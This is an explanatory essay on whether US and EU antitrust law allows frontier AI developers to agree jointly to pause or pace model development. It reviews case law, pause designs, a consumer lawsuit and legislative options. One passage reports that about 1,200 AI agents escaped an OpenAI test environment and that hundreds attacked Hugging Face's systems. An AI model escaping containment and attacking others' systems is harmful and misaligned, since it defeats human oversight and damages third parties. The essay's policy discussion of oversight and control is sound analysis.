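A pacing agreement, in which frontier developers agree to slow or pause the development of more capable models, looks like a limit on output because rivals agree to offer customers less for a time. The Supreme Court said in *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984) that courts ordinarily condemn such limits under the per se rule. It made an exception for a cap on televised college football games because a sports league can't exist unless rival teams agree on some rules, but it still struck down the cap under the rule of reason.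 AI developers would have trouble claiming the same exception, since each can build a model without the others' consent.

The legal risk also depends on how developers design a pause. In 2023 Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed that when a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, its developer should stop work on it and rivals should stop work on similar models until safeguards are in place. Felstead assesses four versions of this scheme.

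| Version | Risk under section 1 |
|---|---|
| Each developer decides for itself whether to stop | Low, because there is no agreement |
| Developers sign a contract with one another | High, because a court may apply the per se rule |
| Each developer signs a contract with the same outside auditor | Lower, but one developer's failed test still halts its rivals |
| A law requires developers to stop | None |

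A pause is more likely to hold if developers commit to it, notify one another, check compliance and punish cheating. Felstead points out in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (2026) that these steps also prove that an agreement exists.

The Justice Department, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), state attorneys general and private plaintiffs can all sue, and private plaintiffs can recover three times their losses. If customers proved the full $600 billion loss in the running example, the developers would owe $1.8 trillion. A 1% chance of that judgment has an expected cost of $18 billion, more than four times what the extra safety is worth to the developers. Customers would struggle to prove the value of a model that nobody released, but few company lawyers would want to rely on that.

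### Public safety as a defense

The National Society of Professional Engineers forbade its members to discuss fees with clients who had not yet chosen an engineer. It argued that price competition would lead to cheap, hasty designs that endangered the public. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected this defense without deciding whether it was true. The Court held that Congress had already chosen competition, so nobody could defend a restraint by arguing that competition itself is harmful. It added that badly made cars, drugs, food and aircraft parts can also hurt people, and that an exception for dangerous products would amount to repealing the Sherman Act.

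The case for a pacing agreement is uncomfortably similar. Developers say that competition on speed leads to unsafe models, just as the engineers said that competition on price led to unsafe buildings. Felstead suggests that a court might still treat AI differently because the risks are catastrophic and fall mostly on people who are not party to any transaction. But a collapsing bridge also kills drivers who never hired the engineer, so the second difference is weaker than it looks.

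There are better grounds for distinguishing the cases. After a bridge collapses, survivors can sue and officials can tighten the building code, whereas extinction would leave nobody to do either. The engineers' rule was also permanent and covered every project, while a pause can be short and depend on a failed test. When the Court struck down the rule, building codes and licensing still protected the public, but if a court struck down a pacing agreement today, there might be no law to take its place.

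However, a judge who accepted these arguments would be making the exception the Court refused to create, and would have to decide how dangerous a product must be to qualify. Other industries would soon claim the exception too. The Court has also been strict with sympathetic groups. In 1990 it ruled against lawyers who represented poor defendants in Washington, DC, and had jointly refused new cases until the city raised their fees. The lawyers argued that better pay would give their clients a better defense, but the Court applied the per se rule. AI's special features are good reasons for Congress to change the law, but they give developers little reason to expect an exception from a court.

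### Benefits in another market

Even if a court agreed to consider safety, most of the benefit in the running example would go to people who buy nothing from the developers. The closest recent Supreme Court case is *NCAA v. Alston* (2021), about limits on what colleges could offer student athletes. The limits harmed athletes in the market for their labor, but the NCAA, which runs college sports, defended the limits by citing a benefit in a different market. It argued that fans value college games partly because the players are amateurs.

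The lower courts considered this benefit and still found some of the limits illegal, and the Supreme Court unanimously agreed. Some outside parties had urged the Court not to let a gain in one market excuse harm in another. The Court did not decide that question because the parties to the case had not raised it.

Developers could therefore argue that benefits outside their market are not automatically irrelevant. But the benefit in *Alston*, wider choice for sports fans, was still a competitive one. A lower risk of death for 290 million people who are not customers doesn't improve competition in any market. The Court also refused to make allowances for the NCAA's educational and social aims, and said such requests belong with Congress. That refusal probably matters more for a pacing agreement than the question the Court left open.

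### From a conditional offer to a lawsuit

By June 2026, Anthropic's research institute had published an essay on AI systems that design their own successors. In it, the institute said that the company expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. The institute asked for several well-resourced developers in more than one country to stop under the same conditions, and added that a credible pause must specify what triggers it, what ends it and who decides. Felstead replied that under current law Anthropic's lawyers might have good reason to advise against agreeing to a joint pause.

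In July about 1,200 AI agents escaped from a test environment at OpenAI, and hundreds of them attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to Holland & Knight. Amodei cited this incident in September, along with AI's growing role in building its own successors, as a reason to slow down. "We Must Pace the Frontier" proposes three steps:

1. Each developer gives outside evaluators the kind of access its own employees have.
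2. Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic could take the first step without an agreement, and it committed to doing so immediately. Amodei wrote that parts of the second step were "legally challenging" and would need government support, and a footnote suggested government mediation or waivers of antitrust restrictions. Mediation alone might not protect companies from antitrust liability. In a 1940 case against oil companies that had propped up gasoline prices, the Supreme Court said officials' informal approval would not have given the companies immunity.

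Miller reports in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (2026) that the head of Google DeepMind, like Altman and Musk, endorsed a version of the plan within hours. Two days later, Altman said that OpenAI did not intend to wait for an exemption or a new law. The next day, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

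On 18 September four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in a federal court in California. They allege that the companies agreed to slow the improvement of competing products, and they want triple damages and an order to stop. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the complaint relies almost entirely on public statements and doesn't allege that the safety concerns are fake. The complaint treats Amodei's essay as the offer and the other companies' responses as acceptance, and cites the request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew they were taking a legal risk.

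The plaintiffs' main difficulty is proving an agreement. Companies may lawfully slow down at the same time if each makes its own decision, even if each hopes the others will follow. Endorsing a proposal for future coordination, partly by governments, is also different from promising a rival that you will hold back a model. The weeks of private work that Lehane described could matter more than the public statements. Exchanging test methods would probably be lawful, but discussing release dates would be much harder to defend.

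### What the officials said

Current and former antitrust officials mostly opposed a special exemption. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said that regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning it would protect the leading companies from new rivals. Lina Khan, a former FTC chair, argued that existing laws already cover dangerous or defective products. Mondaq also quotes Stanley Woodward, who was running the Justice Department's antitrust division, as saying that any leading developer with a concern "would get a meeting". Jonathan Kanter, a former head of that division, said that companies don't need to coordinate to make safe products and that the law doesn't prohibit legitimate collaboration on safety.

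Kanter's point is convincing for joint testing or warnings about security flaws, but less so for a race in which a developer that slows down alone loses ground and barely reduces the danger. Officials who say current law is sufficient may mean that it permits all legitimate cooperation, or that a joint slowdown isn't legitimate. The second view is defensible, but it is a judgment about AI policy as well as antitrust law.

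Suspicion of the companies' motives is common on the right as well as the left. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* argues that heavy regulation would hurt new companies most. It also points to financial and family ties between Anthropic and METR, one of the evaluators that Amodei favors. AI companies still asked both Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would let them slow down together, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

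### OpenAI's proposal for agreed limits

On 30 November Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human abilities. A developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before crossing each limit, and the limits would rise as safeguards and human abilities improved. The first limit would depend on whether people can still reliably monitor what a model does. According to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), OpenAI would measure progress partly by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts the next piece of text. OpenAI had paused training and testing of its most capable models in September. It argued that common standards would let developers be careful without losing ground to rivals.

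That argument could hurt OpenAI in court, because a plaintiff could describe protection from falling behind competitors as protection from competition. The September pause was lawful if OpenAI decided on it alone. If several developers promised not to cross a limit until they had safeguards, they would be agreeing on what to build and when.

OpenAI's proposal doesn't specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a developer that ignored the limit, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*. It also gives governments no specific role. Hours earlier, Amodei had published a second essay in which he called for a law instead. Under that law, public agencies or licensed testers could block the training or release of a model, and developers would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable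 model to build its successor. The two plans would restrict developers in similar ways, but Amodei's carries much less legal risk because the government would impose the restrictions.

News reports up to early December mention neither a ruling in the consumers' lawsuit nor new federal guidance on cooperation over AI safety.

### Five routes to a lawful slowdown

Developers that want to slow down together have several legal routes. For each one, the table shows who would have to weigh the danger of a catastrophe against the loss of competition.

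| Route | Who would do the weighing | Protection from private lawsuits |
|---|---|---|
| Business review letter | Justice Department lawyers, case by case | None |
| New collaboration guidelines | The Justice Department and the FTC, in advance | None |
| National Cooperative Research and Production Act | A court, but only for effects on competition | Lower damages, but not for a pause |
| Statutory exemption | Congress, when it chooses which risks to cover | Strong, if the companies can prove their purpose |
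| Legal duty to stop | Congress and a safety regulator | Full, for what the law requires |

A company can request a business review letter by describing a planned agreement and asking the Justice Department whether it would sue. The department can say yes, say no or decline to answer. The process often takes months, and a favorable answer states only the department's present intention, so it could still sue later. Felstead suggests developers may not have asked because a refusal to answer would leave them more exposed than before. The official who answers could also change. President Trump nominated Adam Candeub in July to lead the antitrust division, according to Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026).

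Guidelines would help many companies at once. The Justice Department and the FTC withdrew their 2000 guidelines on cooperation between competitors in December 2024, over Ferguson's dissent. The agencies were working on a replacement by July 2026, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026). The old guidelines presumed that joint research was lawful if at least three independent research efforts could compete with it. That condition would be hard to meet if all the leading developers joined.

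Woodward alluded to another model, a 2014 statement that reassured companies about sharing technical information on cyberattacks. A similar statement on AI could cover information about dangerous capabilities and failed safeguards, but it wouldn't settle whether companies may coordinate release dates. Judges may find agency guidance persuasive but don't have to follow it.

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which grew out of a 1984 law to encourage joint research, guarantees that judges will assess qualifying joint ventures under the rule of reason. Companies that notify the government in advance also face single rather than triple damages. The law probably covers joint safety tests, but it excludes agreements that restrict the supply of a product. In *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (2026), Felstead proposes an exception for temporary, reviewable restrictions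 that respond to a specific danger.

That amendment would exempt a pause from the per se rule, but a court might still find the pause unlawful. Under the act, judges must consider factors "affecting competition", so a court could still reject safety as a justification, as the Supreme Court did in the engineers' case. Congress would also have to specify that a lower risk of catastrophe counts as a justification.

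A bipartisan bill introduced on 23 July, the Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act, goes further and would protect companies that share information about listed AI risks or coordinate delays to address them. The list includes help with biological weapons and serious loss of the ability to oversee or shut down an AI system. According to Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, whose writers helped develop the idea and support the bill, companies would have to prove that they acted in good faith and only to address those risks, and notify the Justice Department before a joint delay. A court could still stop a delay that was reasonably likely to increase the danger.

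As Just Security describes it, the bill would not require anyone to compare the safety gained with the cost to customers. If the delay in the running example cut the risk by only 0.001 percentage points, it would bring $34 billion worth of safety at a cost of $1 trillion but could still qualify. The test of purpose might also exclude good agreements. Developers that saved $500 billion on canceled projects would find it hard to prove that safety was their only aim, even if the delay benefited the country.

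A legal duty to stop avoids most of these problems. Companies that obey a law are not conspiring, and elected officials decide how much safety is worth its cost. Felstead considers this the cleanest solution and the least likely in the near term. Developers can legally lobby together for such a law, because the Supreme Court has held since 1961 that joint lobbying doesn't violate the Sherman Act.

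Felstead also mentions the Defense Production Act, which lets the president approve voluntary agreements between companies for national defense and gives those companies a defense against antitrust claims. Under the Act, the executive branch would do the weighing without a new law from Congress, but it would have to present a slowdown as a national defense measure.

### Whether antitrust agencies should do the weighing

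The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) put the question to a panel of antitrust experts in November. Most opposed a formal exemption but saw some value in guidance. One contributor objected to letting agencies or courts offset harm to competition with safety benefits, calling this "beyond the remit and expertise of the agencies". The contributor also thought that *Professional Engineers* arguably forbids such offsetting, and that officials who accepted one social goal would go on to accept others.

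The objection has solid support in earlier cases. In 1972 the Supreme Court ruled against small supermarket chains that had divided up territories, which the chains said helped them compete with larger ones. It held that Congress, not private companies or courts, must decide whether to sacrifice competition in one part of the economy for more of it in another. Weighing competition against survival is harder still, because agency economists could estimate the $600 billion that customers lose in the running example but have no special ability to judge whether a year's delay cuts the risk by 0.1 percentage points or by 0.01.

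Another contributor recalled that industries have often used safety to justify standards that harm competition. In a case the Supreme Court decided in 1988, makers of steel electrical conduit packed a fire-safety association's meeting with new members, who voted to keep a rival plastic product out of its code. An agency without technical expertise might have trouble telling such a scheme from a real safety measure.

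If no other body can approve a pause, however, antitrust officials who refuse to weigh safety are in effect valuing it at zero, which is close to Kaplow's complaint about ignoring benefits outside the market. With an outside auditor, technical experts would decide whether a model had failed its test. Antitrust officials would check that the developers stopped no more work than the failure required and didn't discuss prices. That is much closer to their usual job, although somebody would still have to decide which failures justify a pause.

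The contributor who raised the objection preferred guidance to an exemption because agencies can change guidance more easily than Congress can change a law. Guidance works for sharing safety research, which may not require a trade-off, but it doesn't work for a pause, because permitting one would require the agencies to make the trade-off that the contributor says they shouldn't make.

Felstead also opposes a general exemption and accepts that antitrust officials have good reason to distrust agreements between rivals. But Felstead thinks fear of lawsuits discourages useful cooperation, even where the companies would win. Testimony cited by Just Security gives some support for this. The head of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety group, said antitrust concerns had kept its members from even discussing how to stop foreign companies from copying their models. Companies may also use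 the law as an excuse to avoid cooperation they don't want, and Just Security acknowledges that commercial and personal rivalries play a part.

The objection about expertise is therefore a strong argument against asking a court or an antitrust agency to approve a trillion-dollar pause, though it hardly justifies having no one decide. One panelist proposed regulating AI directly, which would give the decision to officials whose job is to judge the danger.

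### How EU law would treat a pause

European law allows safety into the calculation more readily. Hua and Belfield (2021), in *AI & Antitrust*, examine how it applies to 14 forms of cooperation between AI companies. Article 101(1) of the EU's main treaty on competition bans agreements whose object or effect is to restrict competition. Limits on output and payments to rivals for delaying a product usually count as restrictions by object, so the European Commission doesn't need to prove any harmful effect. The companies can still seek an exemption under Article 101(3) if they prove that the agreement meets four conditions:

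- It improves production or promotes technical or economic progress.
- Consumers receive a fair share of the benefit.
- Every restriction is indispensable.
- Substantial competition remains.

Hua and Belfield count safety improvements among the possible benefits, so the Commission or a court could weigh them against higher prices or lower output. But companies must show how likely and how large each benefit is, and nobody can estimate either with much confidence for an AI catastrophe. The delay in the running example would also leave customers $100 billion worse off, and regulators might reply that a safety standard would work without a joint pause. Exemptions for restrictions by object are possible in theory but rare.

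Another possible way around the ban comes from a 2002 case in which the EU's highest court upheld a Dutch bar association rule that kept lawyers from forming partnerships with accountants. The court reasoned that the association could reasonably consider the rule necessary for the proper practice of law. This ruling is almost the opposite of the one in the American engineers' case. Hua and Belfield caution that the Dutch rule had a public-law character, which a private agreement between AI developers would lack.

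Hua and Belfield conclude that carefully structured cooperation need not raise serious competition concerns. Their conclusion is more reassuring for research cooperation and common standards than for a joint pause. EU law defines an agreement broadly enough to include informal understandings, even if companies never carry them out.

EU competition law applies to American companies if their agreement has a significant effect in Europe, so an exemption from Congress would not protect them there. The Commission can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide annual revenue. For a developer with revenue of $50 billion, the maximum fine would be $5 billion, which is small compared with the $100 billion that the delay already costs it. But the Commission can also order the developers to end the agreement and fine them for every day they continue.
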